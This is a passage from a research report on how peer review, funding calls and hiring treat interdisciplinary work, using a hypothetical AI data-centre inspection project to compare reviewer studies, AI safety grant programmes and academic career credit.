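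Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that reviewers marked down work close to their own expertise. This is the reverse of a simple explanation for the evaluation penalty, that reviewers mark down work far from their expertise. The researchers ran a real grant competition at an American medical school, with 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators and applicants didn't know one another's identities.

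Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, which is large compared with a standard deviation of 1.7 points after adjusting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. The researchers think that experts notice more problems in work close to their own field. Their results didn't fit the suspicion that evaluators were protecting their own interests.

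This partly helps a mixed paper. The machine learning reviewer may be hard on the classifier but fairly generous about the law, and the lawyer may do the opposite. This generosity doesn't help science if it lets mistakes through, but it counteracts an evaluation penalty.

Scores rose with small amounts of novelty, but evaluators marked down the most novel proposals about as much as those close to their own field. Projects that join fields for the first time are likely to be among the most novel, so this penalty could cancel what they gain from being far from the evaluator's field. The experiment covered first-stage ideas from single applicants, and reviewers may treat a finished paper with data differently.

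Reviewers with broad expertise may notice different things from specialists. Lane (2023), in *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation*, analysed comments from a field experiment on evaluating designs. Evaluators with one kind of expertise concentrated on the details of components, while those with several kinds looked more at how the whole design worked. The data-centre paper's main contribution would be that its sensor, classifier and inspection rule work together, and three specialists could each review the paper competently without assessing that.

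### Penalty or weaker papers?

None of this establishes that reviewers undervalue mixed work. A lower score counts as an evaluation penalty only if the papers compared are equally good, and mixed papers may be worse on average. They have less space for each part, and their authors may not know the standard mistakes in one another's fields.

The physics results fit both readings. Papers on mixed topics fared badly mainly when their references weren't also mixed, as one would expect if reviewers were correctly spotting authors who hadn't read enough about a subject new to them. But citing widely may also just reassure reviewers, because each finds familiar names in the bibliography. Interdisciplinary journals treated mixed papers more favorably, which suggests that the audience matters, unless authors send their better mixed papers there. Xiang and colleagues controlled for authors' past publications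 and citations, which are only a rough guide to a manuscript's quality. Boudreau and colleagues likewise couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really were less promising.

A conference could settle much of this by repeating the NeurIPS consistency experiment on mixed papers only. It would send each paper to two panels, one chosen by the usual software and one that included people with experience in both fields. Both panels would read the same papers, so paper quality would be equal. If the panels disagreed about as often as in 2021, around 80 papers would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point penalty, the size in the invented example. Detecting a 1.2-point penalty would take over 12,000 papers, more than any conference could spare. But the four-premise argument depends on a large penalty, which a small experiment could look for. The conference would still need enough people who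 know both fields to fill the second panels.

### The NeurIPS position paper track

In its first year, 2025, the NeurIPS position paper track accepted 40 of the 496 papers that reached full consideration. That is about 8%, roughly a third of the main track's 24.5% acceptance rate. At first glance, the gap suggests a severe penalty for submitting something other than a standard technical paper.

However, NeurIPS (2025) explains that the chairs chose to keep the programme small so that they could give each accepted author more attention, including new presentation formats and help communicating the argument. At the main track's rate, they would have accepted about 122 papers. The 8% acceptance rate is therefore very weak evidence of what reviewers thought, and the chairs acknowledged that some high-scoring papers were not accepted.

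Their other reasons for rejecting papers matter more for cross-disciplinary work. They turned down some technically strong papers because the subject needed specialised expertise that might limit discussion, or because the paper concentrated on technical methods. A paper that combines power measurements with treaty law needs more specialised expertise than most. It could have lost its place to a paper that more of the audience could discuss, even if all its reviewers had liked it.

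Some technical papers had not reached the reviewers. Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, report that the track desk-rejected 140 of its 657 submissions. They mention that one common type was the "semi-technical" paper, which typically urged the community to adopt its authors' own method and offered benchmarks as evidence. Sending a paper that promotes a method to the main track is sensible. The data-centre paper would have a better claim to be a position paper, but it might look much the same in a quick screening.

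Reviewing also went badly. NeurIPS (2026) reports that around 35% of the track's reviewers were unresponsive. If reviewers dropped out independently, a paper with three reviewers would have had a 27% chance of keeping them all. The organisers had to recruit many emergency reviewers and announced decisions late, so some authors missed the deadlines for other conferences. A last-minute replacement is probably good enough for a paper on a familiar topic, but a paper that spans fields may have lost the only reviewer who understood, for example, the hardware.

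Authors had little chance to correct reviewers' mistakes. The track had replaced the usual written reply to reviewers with a survey of authors, partly because of research suggesting that such replies can expose reviewers to bullying. The chairs read the surveys before deciding, but authors couldn't discuss possible changes with the reviewers. A security researcher can often correct a reviewer's misreading of the threat model in a paragraph, and reviewers have more chances to make that kind of mistake when a paper spans fields.

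For 2026, NeurIPS moved the track's timetable closer to the main conference's, allowed authors and reviewers to discuss papers, and aimed for acceptance standards closer to those of the other tracks. Reviewers who miss their deadlines may have to wait for the reviews of their own papers, even papers in another track. In response to complaints of a bias against technical topics, the chairs said they thought some of the rejected papers had belonged in the main track, but conceded that the reviewer pool may have been skewed towards certain kinds of expertise. The tracks now recruit reviewers from a shared pool.

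A shared pool of reviewers should make it easier to find someone who understands a classifier, but it may not help with the law, since most NeurIPS reviewers work in machine learning. The track also invited experts from a range of disciplines to volunteer as area chairs, according to a notice carried by Feedbagel, a site that collects blog feeds. That could matter more than the pool, because an area chair with a background in law can recognise when a paper needs a lawyer to review it.

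Submissions rose to 969 in 2026, but NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published an acceptance rate yet. A higher rate wouldn't show that reviewers had become fairer to mixed papers, because the size of the programme, the reviewer pool and the rules for authors all changed in the same year.

### The Alignment Journal

A new publication could choose its reviewers paper by paper from the start. The Alignment Journal, a philanthropically funded journal for AI alignment research, has begun inviting submissions of selected papers and plans to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It starts with eight senior editors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is funding its first year, with further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

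The Alignment Journal has published plans to draw reviewers from the whole research community, including neighbouring disciplines. Editors would announce the papers under review so that any researcher could volunteer or nominate someone else, and would also use language models to suggest candidates. This suits papers that span fields, because an engineer who has never submitted to an alignment venue won't be in a conference's reviewer pool but might volunteer to review a paper on her speciality.

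The journal also intends to pay reviewers, most likely between \$500 and \$2,000 per paper. One proposed schedule pays \$100 plus \$20 a page, and doubles this for an excellent review. It adds \$100 for each week saved against a four-week deadline and \$300 for writing a "reviewer abstract". A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn \$600. The organisers recognise that some people couldn't take the money, including most government employees and some foreign students. That matters for subjects like data-centre inspections, where many experts may work for governments. The journal would offer to donate their fee to charity instead, which the organisers admit is a much weaker incentive.

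A reviewer abstract is a short public guide to an accepted paper, written by one of its reviewers and printed by the journal beside the authors' own abstract. It describes the paper's contribution, its weaknesses and the readers who would benefit. This is a convenience for work within one field but could be much more useful for a paper that spans fields, because a treaty lawyer who can't judge a classifier can still read a specialist's plain account of where it fails.

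The organisers tried both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered \$200 for a useful review, \$400 for an excellent one and another \$100 for the reviewer abstract, at a cost of roughly \$850 per paper. In one abstract, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann explained that a paper on decision theory rested on strong assumptions and was valuable more for clarifying concepts than for surprising theorems. The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to argue over these abstracts, but very few did.

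The trial provides less evidence about the effect of payment. First reports arrived promptly and replies after the conference were slow, but the organisers couldn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the conference deadline. They hadn't yet paid anyone or asked reviewers what they thought. Cost would also limit how far other venues could copy the idea. At the ODYSSEY rate, reviewing the 496 papers in the 2025 NeurIPS position track would have cost about \$420,000. A conference could more easily afford to pay only the specialists it can't find among its usual reviewers.

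The data-centre paper would probably not benefit from any of this, because the journal is starting with foundational work. It is looking for theorems, formal frameworks, precise conceptual arguments and other claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. It welcomes cross-disciplinary work that connects alignment with economics, statistics, physics or moral philosophy. But it says it is currently unlikely to review papers on AI governance or security engineering, and it will usually reject work on attacks and defences that doesn't engage with theory.

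The organisers have two practical reasons for this. They think they can review a field well only if they have a good editor in it, and they worry that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal in a technical subject. Both concerns are reasonable, but they mean that a journal founded to fix peer review is starting with the work its existing editors can judge most confidently. It may take governance and security papers later, but it would need editors who know those fields well enough to choose the reviewers.

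## How grant categories treat mixed projects

Before reviewers can judge the data-centre paper, a funder decides from a plan whether the team can do the work. Suppose the team wants \$600,000 (an invented figure) to pay an engineer, a security researcher and a treaty lawyer for a year and rent some chips.

### From application to award

The team first has to choose a grant category, usually by comparing its project with the scope printed in each call. Agency staff may then send the proposal somewhere else. Myers explains in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) that each proposal to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) belongs to two groups. A peer review group for its branch of science judges its quality, but it competes for money against the other proposals at the same disease institute. Specialists in bacteria could therefore review a proposal that competes for money at the National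 Cancer Institute.

An AI safety funder could use this arrangement by having hardware security experts review the team's sensor and paying for the project from a governance budget. At most agencies, though, the category that funds a project also supplies its reviewers. A mixed project can then fail before anyone assesses it. Staff at the machine learning programme refer the team to the security programme, whose staff refer it to the law programme, all of them giving honest advice about their own programme's scope. If these referrals happen by email before the deadline, the project never appears in the funder's statistics.

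Next, staff check eligibility, which depends on where the applicants work, what kind of institution employs them, how much money they want and for how long. Mixed teams often span several kinds of institution, which gives them more ways to break a rule. A British scheme may require a British lead applicant, and an American agency may be reluctant to pay a partner abroad. Some philanthropies cap overheads at a level that suits a think tank but not a university. The team can often get round such rules by making one member a subcontractor, but that person then gets less credit for winning the grant.

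Proposals that pass these checks usually go to outside reviewers and then to a panel, which ranks them. The agency funds projects from the top of the list until the money runs out. Reviewers for a mixed proposal are as hard to find as reviewers for a mixed paper, and they have less evidence to work with because the team hasn't built anything yet. They can't check whether the sensor, the classifier and the inspection rule fit together, so they have to judge whether three people from different fields will manage to make them fit. Bammer argues in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded* that researchers from a single discipline may be ill-equipped to assess this integration, and that different kinds of interdisciplinary project may need different kinds of review.

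Philanthropies often let a programme officer decide instead of a panel, after reading a short first pitch and asking a few experts for advice. This can help a mixed project, since one enthusiastic officer can back an idea that a panel would have ranked in the middle. But funding then depends on whether that officer understands the relevant fields, such as hardware or treaties.

### Success rates of mixed proposals

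The largest study of complete application records is *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016). It analysed all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. The programme covers every academic field, and applicants must divide their project by percentage among 1,238 field codes. Bromham and colleagues used these percentages to give each proposal a score $d$, adapting a measure ecologists use for species diversity. The score is 0 for a project in one field and approaches 1 for an even split between very distant fields. For example, a project joining biology and art scores higher than one joining biochemistry and genetics.

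The line they fitted to the results gives the chance of funding as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1.355 + 0.403d}}$$

A single-field proposal ($d = 0$) has a 20.5% chance of success. The chance falls to 17.4% at $d = 0.5$ and to 14.7% for the most mixed proposals ($d = 1$), a drop of more than a quarter from the single-field level.

Bromham and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the lower success of mixed proposals. The pattern held after they allowed for the main field and the type of university. Proposals with more investigators did slightly better, so large teams weren't the cause. If less successful fields were just pulling down their more successful partners, the less successful fields would have gained from mixing, but success fell with mixing in nearly every field.

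Their only measure of a proposal's quality was the council's decision, so they couldn't rule out that mixed proposals were worse. They acknowledged that average quality might differ.

Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2019), in *Evaluation in Research Funding Agencies*, tried to get at quality by looking at what happened after the award. They separate penalising a kind of team from being biased against it. A funder penalises diverse teams if diversity lowers their chance of a grant. It is biased only if diversity also raises their chance of producing successful research. If $f$ is the value the funder attaches to a proposal, $g$ the quality of the eventual results and $D$ the team's diversity, bias means

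$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial D} < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\partial g}{\partial D} > 0$$

The data cover 17,835 applications to the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) from 1996 to 2007, each involving at least one engineer from one of 40 universities. The council funded 34% of all the applications, 37.2% of those from the least diverse teams and 28.3% of those from the most diverse, although the two groups had similar citation records, seniority and experience of applying.

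However, that 8.9-point gap combines three kinds of diversity. The most diverse teams were above the median in the range of fields they had published in, the share of members with doctorates from another university, and how unequal their citation records were. Only the first resembles working across disciplines. On that measure alone, the estimates imply that each field a team adds to its leader's own lowers the chance of funding by about 1.7 points from the average.

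The evidence of bias is weaker than the evidence of a penalty. Banal-Estañol and colleagues counted a project as successful if its papers ranked in the top quarter of funded projects by citations. Teams with more additional fields were more likely to succeed, but the result barely reached the loosest conventional level of statistical significance, and it disappeared when the analysis included every kind of diversity at once. Two other measures of how evenly a team spread across fields showed no clear link with success. The benefit of having doctorates from several universities was clearer, but researchers from different universities can all work in the same field.

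Comparing the results of mixed teams with those of other teams can also mislead, because only funded projects produce results to count. If the council holds mixed teams to a higher standard, the ones it funds will tend to be unusually good, even if the average mixed proposal is no better than any other. Banal-Estañol and colleagues corrected for this with a model that also uses the council's overall success rate in each quarter, which should affect whether a team gets money but not how good its research is. The correction is sensible but imprecise, because there were only a few hundred multi-member projects.

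The most useful result for a young researcher is that the penalty for additional fields shrank by about 60% when a full professor led the team. The penalty for some other kinds of diversity almost vanished. Diverse teams led by professors showed no clear difference in later success from other diverse teams, so the council seems to have trusted senior people with mixed projects without much evidence that they ran such projects better.

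Both penalties are real but modest. In Australia, single-field proposals were about 1.4 times as likely to be funded as the most mixed ones, and in Britain the least diverse teams were about 1.3 times as likely to be funded as the most diverse. The invented example of expected credit assumed a factor of 2.5 for acceptance. In the version of Kitcher's model where a method needs nine people, cutting the reward by the Australian ratio would leave each member of the neglected group with at best a 2.7% chance of the prize, which is still better than the 2% chance on the popular method. A penalty this size wouldn't empty the field by itself, though researchers would still have to move into it as a group.

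### Why interdisciplinary researchers can still do well

Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance*, tracked researchers instead of proposals and reached a more encouraging conclusion. They used data on 44,419 grants from seven British research councils between 2006 and 2018. Each council covers a broad area, such as medicine or engineering. They classed researchers as interdisciplinary if they had won funding from at least two councils.

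They matched 709 of these researchers with 709 others who had won grants from only one council. The pairs had similar records between 2006 and 2010, including the number and value of their grants, their university's rank and their citations. Over the following eight years, the interdisciplinary researchers won an average of 0.23 more grants each, and the average value of their grants ranked 3.35 percentile points higher. In a separate comparison of 958 pairs, their papers ranked three to four percentile points lower for citations.

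This doesn't contradict the Australian result. Sun and colleagues had no records of rejected proposals, so they measured how many grants people won, not their success rates. A researcher who submits ten proposals with a 20% chance each wins two grants on average. One who submits fifteen with a 15% chance each wins 2.25, a difference close to the one Sun and colleagues found. The second researcher gets more money but has to write five more proposals. People who work in two areas also have more funding calls to apply to.

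Moreover, a researcher with grants from two councils may never have proposed a mixed project. Someone could win an engineering grant for a sensor and a medical grant for a clinical trial, each written for a single discipline. If so, the study shows that having two specialisms helps researchers win funding, while Bromham and colleagues show that combining both in one proposal makes it less likely to be funded. The data-centre team could likewise ask one funder to pay for the classifier and another for the legal analysis, but then neither grant would cover the overall design.

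The British schemes also mostly required lead applicants to hold permanent posts, so the comparison leaves out researchers who worked across fields but left academia before getting one. This fits with the advantage professors had at the EPSRC, and it means the long-run result offers little reassurance to a doctoral student.

The two British studies conflict more directly on citations. This may be partly because Banal-Estañol and colleagues counted unusually successful projects, while Sun and colleagues compared averages. Both results can be right if mixed work produces more big successes and more failures. Neither measure would capture an inspection rule that negotiators adopted but nobody cited.

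### The price of a change of direction

A funder that wants more work on a neglected problem can issue a targeted call for it. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) points out that agencies have long assumed scientists will adjust their research to such calls, without knowing whether they do or what it costs.

Myers tested this with NIH data on how scientists responded to targeted calls. The abstract of his working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that persuading a scientist to shift direction by one standard deviation took four times the money, or an extra \$1 million a year. Myers describes a shift of that size as small. The figures imply a starting level of about \$330,000 a year. The published version's abstract gives no figure but still calls the switching costs large. A summary by the American Economic Association adds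 that scientists responded much more to calls close to their existing work.

At that price, moving three people would cost an extra \$3 million a year, five times the data-centre team's whole budget. The real cost would probably be lower, because biomedical laboratories are expensive and their leaders have more to lose from changing topic than a recent graduate who came into AI safety to reduce the danger. The team's members may also not have to change topic much. A security researcher who already breaks sensors can keep doing that if someone else handles the treaty.

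When funders call for "interdisciplinary research on AI verification", they ask everyone to work in an unfamiliar field. They can ask for a smaller change from each specialist by describing the attack problem in security terms and the access problem in legal terms, then paying the specialists to work together.

Myers also found that targeted calls might be worth the extra cost, because the scientists who pursued them appeared to be more productive. This is encouraging for premise 4 of the incentive argument because it suggests money can make up for missing rewards. But it takes a lot of money and a funder that has already noticed the problem.

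### Calls from AI safety funders

The main AI safety funders have defined their grant categories quite differently. Their calls open and close within months, so the table is a guide to what they have been willing to support, not a list of current deadlines.

| Funder and call | Scope | Eligible applicants | Sums | Awards | Mixed problems named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety (2025) | 21 topics, mostly model behaviour, oversight and interpretability | Anyone | About \$40m planned over five months | Individual grants in a public database | No |
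| Coefficient Giving, AI governance (2025) | Six areas, including technical AI governance, law and international governance | Anyone | Varies by project | Individual grants in a public database | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project (2025–26) | Alignment and control of AI systems | Researchers in any country | £50,000 to £1m each | 60 projects in the first round | Yes, within alignment |
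| UK AI Security Institute, Systemic Safety Grants (2024–25) | Risks from AI across society and infrastructure | UK-based organisations, with partners abroad | Up to £200,000 each | About 20 projects | Yes |
| US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023–24) | Safety of systems with machine-learned parts | Mainly US universities and nonprofits | \$20m planned | \$10.9m in the first round | Only among technical fields |
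| US National Science Foundation, Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (2025) | Security and privacy, including their social side | Mainly US universities and nonprofits | Up to \$1.2m for a research project | Hundreds since the original programme began in 2012 | Yes |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety science (2024–25) | Scientific basis for testing and improving AI safety | Universities and other research organisations | Up to \$500,000 each | 27 projects, \$10m in total | No |
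| AI Safety Fund (2024–25) | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content | Independent researchers at universities, nonprofits and startups | A fund of over \$10m | 11 grants worth over \$5m in the 2025 cohort | Yes, AI with one risk area |

The data-centre project fits Coefficient Giving's governance call best. Technical AI governance is one of that call's six areas, and the lawyer's part falls under two others, so the team could describe the whole project openly. The technical safety call fits poorly because its topics concern what models do and how people can oversee them. Having two separate calls does this project little harm because the governance call covers all of it.

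The team would have more trouble at the UK AI Security Institute. The Alignment Project welcomes methods from many disciplines, including economics and complexity theory, but they must all serve the aim of keeping AI systems under control. An inspector checking on a government has a different aim. The Systemic Safety Grants are closer to the team's purpose, but they cover AI already used in places such as hospitals and banks, and £200,000 would pay for well under half of the team's budget. The team could ask for money to test the sensor alone, but it would then be studying a single component again.

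The two American government programmes would split the project differently. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems funded work on safety guarantees for machines that learn, which wouldn't cover inspecting a data centre. The cybersecurity programme could pay for the sensor and for attempts to forge its readings. Its scope also includes social science, so reviewers might welcome a study of how inspectors and operators behave. Drafting inspection rights would be harder to justify, because the National Science Foundation funds research rather than the writing of treaties.

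Schmidt Sciences seeks research that advances the scientific understanding of AI systems, so the classifier might qualify as a measurement problem, but the lawyer would have little to do. Its 2026 call on trustworthy AI offered far larger sums, including a tier for projects of \$1 million to \$5 million or more. That would be enough to fund a joint team, but the topics again centred on misaligned models and their oversight.

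The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The fund's cybersecurity call covered what AI can do for attackers and defenders, so a tamper-proof sensor in a data centre would fit it poorly. AI companies would also be partly funding a method for inspecting their own chips. They might well agree to this if they expected regulation anyway, but the team would need to protect its independence.

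One of the eight calls fits the whole project, and several fit part of it. None excludes cross-disciplinary work as such; the obstacle is mostly what each call is meant to fund. For example, a call for alignment research could be open to ten disciplines and still not cover a project that combines security and law to check compliance with a treaty.

### What calls for mixed work have paid for

A call that invites several disciplines may still fund projects from only one. The first awards under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems went largely to machine learning and control engineering, for work such as safety guarantees for robots that learn. Combining those fields is useful, but a typical engineering department contains both. The programme did little to bring in policy or law, which was not part of its stated scope.

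The AI Safety Fund's awards in biosecurity and cybersecurity connect fields that are further apart. Someone who tests whether a model helps with dangerous biology has to know both biology and models. But each call joined AI to only one other subject, and the usual product was an evaluation, which a small team can finish and publish alone. The Alignment Project's 60 grants show that researchers will respond to a broad, funded call, but we can't tell from the total how many projects joined two fields and how many had mathematicians or economists working separately on alignment.

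The National Science Foundation's older cybersecurity programme is a better precedent for work with lawyers. In 2013 it gave \$3.75 million to the Usable Privacy Policy Project, a team of computer scientists and legal scholars led from Carnegie Mellon University, with partners at Fordham's law school and Stanford. Website privacy policies are legal documents that almost nobody reads, and the team wanted software to pick out what they mean for users. Law students labelled about 23,000 statements in 115 policies about how companies use data, and the computer scientists used the labels to train and test the software.

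The project needed both groups because the engineers didn't know which clauses mattered and the lawyers couldn't read thousands of policies by hand. The team published the labelled policies at a leading conference on language processing, so the computer scientists also got ordinary academic credit. The project shows that a public agency can route, review and pay for work that needs law and machine learning together, but it's one success picked from hundreds of awards, so it can't show how often such grants work. The team also had an advantage that the data-centre team lacks, because the policies were free on the web and no treaty was needed to access them.

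Funders could fairly easily measure how they treat mixed proposals. The Australian study was possible because the council made every applicant divide the project among field codes and kept the data on rejected proposals. If Coefficient Giving and the AI Security Institute recorded the same information and released it without names, outsiders could calculate how many mixed proposals they receive and whether those proposals fare worse than others.

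### Too much abstract governance research?

Some people in AI policy argue that philanthropies already fund plenty of work outside technical alignment, but that it is the wrong kind. They say researchers compare types of regulation and forecast the future, while hardly anyone drafts laws or persuades legislators to vote for them.

In 2025, an American advocate used staff pages and LinkedIn to estimate that about 203 full-time equivalents in the United States did AI governance research and about 56 did advocacy, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He argues for reversing that ratio because each step in policy work supports the next. A general paper helps an analyst improve a specific proposal, which helps a drafter write text, which helps the person persuading Congress to adopt it. Each step is valuable only if enough people work on the next one, so another general paper changes very little when few people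 work on the last steps.

The count is rough. He classified people by quick judgement, kept the list private and left out government staff, who do a good deal of the drafting. Most of the field's institutional funders had also turned down his own organisation, which gives him a reason to think they choose badly. Nor can we conclude from the ratio alone that there is too much research. More lobbyists for a training limit won't make it enforceable if nobody knows how to verify it.

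Tax law accounts for some of the imbalance. American private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying, but they can pay for non-partisan analysis. A cautious foundation will therefore fund a report on inspection options more readily than a campaign for a particular bill.

A law student made nearly the reverse complaint in 2022, arguing that AI safety money went overwhelmingly to technical projects, that technical grantmakers struggled to see why a legal question mattered, and that rejections came without feedback. The student proposed a separate fund for law, policy and social science, with reviewers from those fields. One commenter replied that funders were already interested, and the student conceded that the shortage might be of people. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has since offered something similar to the proposed fund through its governance call.

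The two complaints can both be true, because a funder could have neglected legal work in 2022 and then spent its new governance money on general reports. The complaint about general reports has some merit for data-centre inspections, which already have plenty of overviews but still no combined test. Another overview would fit easily into a governance category but would probably add little.

Drafting alone wouldn't fill the gap, though, because a clause on monthly visits is worth negotiating only if the sensor can resist tampering between visits. A funder persuaded by the complaint could require the data-centre grant to deliver the draft clause as well as the measurements.

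## What universities, laboratories and institutes hire for

A grant would keep the data-centre team together for a year. After that, its members would need jobs, probably separate ones, because few employers would hire an engineer, a security researcher and a treaty lawyer as a group. Each would have to convince an employer that judges work mostly by the standards of one field.

### Computer science departments

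A hiring committee reads papers, listens to a talk and weighs letters from senior researchers. It can't read everything by every applicant, so at first it relies heavily on venue names. In computer science these venues are mostly conferences. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, asked US News to withdraw a ranking based only on journal papers. It argued in its *Statement on US News and World Report Rankings of Computer Science Universities* that such a ranking misrepresents how computer scientists get recognition.

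*Computer Science Rankings* (CSRankings), an alternative ranking, counts papers at selective conferences. In July 2026 its security list consisted of the four main security conferences, and its machine learning list covered conferences from the organisations behind NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and KDD. SaTML, FAccT and SOUPS were missing. AIES was probably missing too, because the conferences in an area are meant to be roughly equal in size, selectivity and impact, and AIES is far smaller than AAAI's main conference. Its absence is less certain because the site identifies its AI conferences only by sponsor, and AAAI is one of the sponsors.

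CSRankings ranks departments, not people, and no committee has to use it, but some evidently look at it. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues*, a list of outlets its computer scientists consider acceptable, marks the conferences that appear in CSRankings.

CSRankings has a heading for interdisciplinary areas, which include human-computer interaction, computational biology, and economics and computation, but nothing for law or policy. According to its *FAQ Computer Science Rankings*, a new area needs at least 50 major American research universities to have published in its top conferences within ten years. The SaTML conference began only in 2023, so it has had less than ten years to attract papers from that many universities.

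The ranking divides each paper equally among its authors, so each author of a five-author paper gets 0.2. If $a_i$ is a department's total in area $i$, its overall score across $n$ areas is

$$\sqrt[n]{\prod_{i=1}^{n}(a_i+1)}$$

Suppose a department has a total of 20 in machine learning and 2 in security, which gives it a score of 7.9 across the two. Hiring someone who adds 3 to these totals raises the score to 8.5 if all 3 are in machine learning, 10.1 if they are split evenly and 11.2 if all 3 are in security. If the new hire publishes only at SaTML, the score stays at 7.9. The ranking therefore doesn't penalize working in two fields, as long as each paper fits into one of them.

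In machine learning and security, the first author of a paper usually did most of the work and the last usually led the group. Those in between get less credit unless a note explains what they did. Cryptographers and theorists often list authors alphabetically, so a committee member from one of those areas may need reminding that the order is meaningful in machine learning and security.

It is also hard to find suitable people to write tenure letters for cross-disciplinary researchers. A department considering someone for tenure asks outside professors to compare the candidate with others at the same career stage, and it generally prefers professors who haven't worked with the candidate. Hardly anyone working on data-centre inspections is at the same stage, and many of the people who know the subject have written papers together. The department will probably end up asking a security professor,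 who can praise the candidate's work on attacks but has to say that the rest is outside her expertise, which a committee can easily mistake for faint praise.

University administrators have long recognised this problem. Klein (2017) describes a survey for a 2004 report in which provosts, who run universities' academic affairs, ranked promotion first among five major obstacles to interdisciplinary research. According to a 2015 report that Klein also cites, most universities lacked comprehensive, explicit criteria for such work. Provosts oversee promotions and have little reason to exaggerate the problem, but their ranking is more than twenty years old and doesn't measure how many candidates were denied promotion because of it.

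### Law schools, laboratories and think tanks

Law schools look for articles in well-regarded law reviews, preferably written alone. Hiring committees ask who did the legal thinking in a co-authored article, especially an engineering paper with a lawyer among its authors. Law professors write the reference letters, and they can judge whether an argument about treaty access is original but not whether the sensor it relies on works. Policy schools are more flexible. They employ economists, political scientists and former officials, and may value testimony or a widely used report, but for tenure-track posts they usually want publications in a recognised discipline.

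AI laboratories care more about what a candidate can do soon after joining. Papers help the candidate get an interview, after which the laboratory can set a coding test, discuss a research problem or offer a trial project. Author order matters less, partly because laboratory papers can have dozens of authors and interviewers ask what the candidate did. Tenure committees try to avoid recommendations from people who have worked closely with the candidate, but laboratories find these the most useful, so a small field where everyone has collaborated is an advantage in laboratory hiring.

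Think tanks want people who can write clearly and quickly about a subject that officials care about. Candidates typically submit a writing sample and name former managers or collaborators as references. A report that a ministry used may count for more than a conference paper, and author order may matter very little.

### One paper and five authors

Suppose SaTML accepts the data-centre paper, and all five authors apply for jobs the following year. The table shows how the conventions above would apply to each of them. The entries are informed guesses, and employers will differ.

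| Author and contribution | Computer science department | Law or policy school | AI laboratory | Think tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: machine learning student, built the classifier | Main credit, at a venue some of the committee won't know | Almost none | Strong evidence of skill | Useful if she can explain it to officials |
| Second: security postdoc, forged the readings | Some | Almost none | Strong, for a security team | Useful |
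| Third: engineer, built the probe | Little | None | Good, for a hardware team | Useful, since few applicants can do this |
| Fourth: treaty lawyer, designed the inspection rule | None | Little, since the paper is co-authored and not in a law review | Some, for a policy team | Strong |
| Fifth: security professor, led the project | Credit for leadership | Little | Some | Some, as an adviser |

Of the co-authors, the lawyer fares worst in her own field, although the project depends on her as much as on anyone. She could also write a sole-authored article on inspectors' rights, but that would take extra months, and her co-authors would have to wait if both papers relied on the same unpublished results.

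CSRankings gives no credit for SaTML papers. If USENIX Security had published the paper instead, each of its five authors would have had a 0.2 share, and the professor's share would have counted for the professor's department. The student's share would count only if she later joined a faculty, and the lawyer's only if her university let her supervise computer science doctorates by herself. If the student had written up the classifier with one colleague for ICML, her share would have been 0.5.

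The laboratory and the think tank give most of the authors some credit, which supports the earlier doubt about whether credit always comes from single disciplines. A team member's best career move may therefore be to leave the university, which makes it harder to keep the team together.

### What happened to scientists who worked across fields

The best evidence on whether conventions like these damage careers comes from other sciences. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, a draft of an article published in 2017, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) studied 854 scientists at 52 American research centres with ties to industry, along with about 32,000 of their articles. They measured how much each article's references mixed fields, using the same index that Xiang and colleagues later applied to physics papers. A scientist at the 80th percentile of mixing had published 8% fewer articles than one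 at the 20th percentile (24 compared with 26) but had 17% more citations (297 compared with 253).

Leahey and colleagues concluded that output was lower mainly because combining distant fields in a single paper slows the work. In a small survey, members of interdisciplinary teams reported more trouble communicating, though the differences were only marginally significant. Scientists lost less output when they worked repeatedly with the same people. Those who published in several fields but kept each paper within one field were more productive than average.

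Reviewers seem to have caused little of the drop in productivity. Among 711 articles at two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones didn't take longer to review. The scientists' working papers that were later published were slightly more interdisciplinary than those that weren't. (The draft describes 220 working papers, but its counts for the two groups add up to 237.) *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017), written after the study was published, repeats its conclusion that the largest hurdle is planning, coordinating and conducting the research.

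This is fairly encouraging for the data-centre team. The earlier calculation of expected credit assumed that a mixed paper takes twice as long as a single-field one. If it takes only 8% longer, and the chance of acceptance falls only to the 22% suggested by the physics study, the single-field paper's advantage shrinks from 25 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Nearly all of the remaining advantage comes from the assumptions about how employers weigh the paper and divide the credit. But the scientists Leahey and colleagues studied mostly combined one science with another. Sensor physics and treaty law are much further apart, so the team might lose considerably more time.

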